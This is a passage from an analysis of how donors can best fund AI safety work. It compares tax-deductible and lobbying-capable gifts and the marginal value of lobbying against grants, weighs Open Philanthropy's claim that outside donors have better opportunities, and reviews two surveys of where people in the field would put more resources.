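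Donors who give to a 501(c)(4) instead of a 501(c)(3) give up a tax deduction. Under the American rules in force since 2026, a donor with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a 501(c)(3) saves about $341,000 in federal tax, so the gift costs the donor about $659,000. A 501(c)(4) gift therefore has to do about 1.5 times as much good per dollar to match it. In the model, this raises the chance of changing a decision that advice needs in order to match grants from 3.1% to 4.7%. Small donors are not affected in the same way, because gifts up to 0.5% of a donor's income bring no deduction. An engineer who earns $3 million and gives $15,000 pays the same for either kind of gift.

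Lobbying money is worth more when less has already been spent, but only up to a point. On the influence curve used earlier, but with the original 2% chance, the next $1 million is worth 2 in a million after $100 million of spending and 6 in a million if nobody has spent anything. Grants are worth 4.7 in a million for each $1 million that the gift really costs the wealthy donor, so lobbying is the better use of money if almost nothing has been spent on it. But donors who favour regulation spent $44.4 million on the 2026 elections. If that counts as earlier spending on the same work, the next $1 million is worth only 3.2 in a million, and grants are better. Election spending and lobbying do different jobs, though, so the true figure is probably between 3.2 and 6 in a million.

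The work a donation funds matters more than the recipient's legal form. A donor who wants to pay for technical advice to an agency or briefings for an AI company can usually give to a 501(c)(3) and keep the tax deduction. The argument for giving to a 501(c)(4) is strongest when a bill is close to a vote and someone has to lobby for it openly.

### What outside donors can fund

In October 2025 Open Philanthropy wrote that it could typically offer outside donors opportunities 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. This gap can last only if Good Ventures cannot or will not fund those projects, because otherwise it would move its money to them and the gap would soon close. On the model's curve, outside donors are then in effect giving to a field that has received between $160 million and $475 million instead of $1 billion.

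Some of the gap comes from grantees that can accept another dollar from Good Ventures for each one they get from an outsider. This isn't quite a free doubling, because Good Ventures could have spent its dollar elsewhere. If a dollar does v at the grantee and m at Good Ventures' marginal grant, the outside donor's dollar adds

v + (v − m) = 2v − m

That equals 2m when the grantee is 1.5 times as good as the marginal grant, and 5m when it is three times as good. The lower end is easy to believe, but the upper end requires Good Ventures to be passing up some exceptional projects, which is possible for conservative policy groups it does not want to fund.

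Open Philanthropy did not show how it calculated the estimate, and it advises donors on these funding opportunities, so it has a reason to describe them favorably. The estimate may also be out of date, because other funders expect to give about five times as much in 2026 as in 2025, enough to fill many of the best funding gaps.

If the estimate is right, an outside donor should expect $1 million to reduce the risk by 6 to 16 in a million, not 3.1. To match that, an ordinary advising effort would need a 6–16% chance of changing a decision. But many of the groups Good Ventures can't fund are themselves policy groups, because politicians care who pays for advice. So the estimate is mainly a reason for outside donors to look for work that Good Ventures can't fund, and only weak evidence about whether that work should be research or influence.

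### What people in the field would fund

Two surveys have asked people in the field where more effort should go. The first, Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, was commissioned by Open Philanthropy and is now mostly of historical interest. In October and November 2022, Räuker and Aird invited 229 people who knew about AI governance to take part, and 107 replied. They asked how respondents would feel about funding for each of 53 possible goals, what overall plan they had for a good outcome, and how large they thought the risk was.

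The think tank gives out the results only on request and limits what readers may share, so the results have had little influence on public debate. They are also old. One of the people behind the survey later commented on Rethink Priorities' page that the survey predated ChatGPT, which opened up many political opportunities, and that later readers might notice odd gaps.

Michael Dickens later reviewed 77 organisations for the same think tank and found that too few of them worked on communication or on getting policies adopted. Respondents at the February 2026 summit had similar views. They chose up to three of 14 kinds of work that they thought most needed significantly more resources, and advocacy, policy and governance, and corporate advocacy ranked near the top. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which came tenth.

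This question was about the next dollar, so it is more relevant here than a survey about what matters most overall. But only 59 people agreed to make their answers public, the organisers had invited people from a fairly close-knit part of the field, and some attendees had read one another's memos before answering. Many also thought the field was shorter of talent than of money, and if they were right, their votes are more useful to people choosing jobs than to funders.

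Neither survey collected the estimates required for the model. Before each campaign, advisers could record their estimated chances of getting a meeting, changing the decision and making the change last. A funder could compare those estimates with the outcomes a few years later. A few dozen such records would narrow the table's range for the chance of changing a decision, currently 0.1% to 20%.
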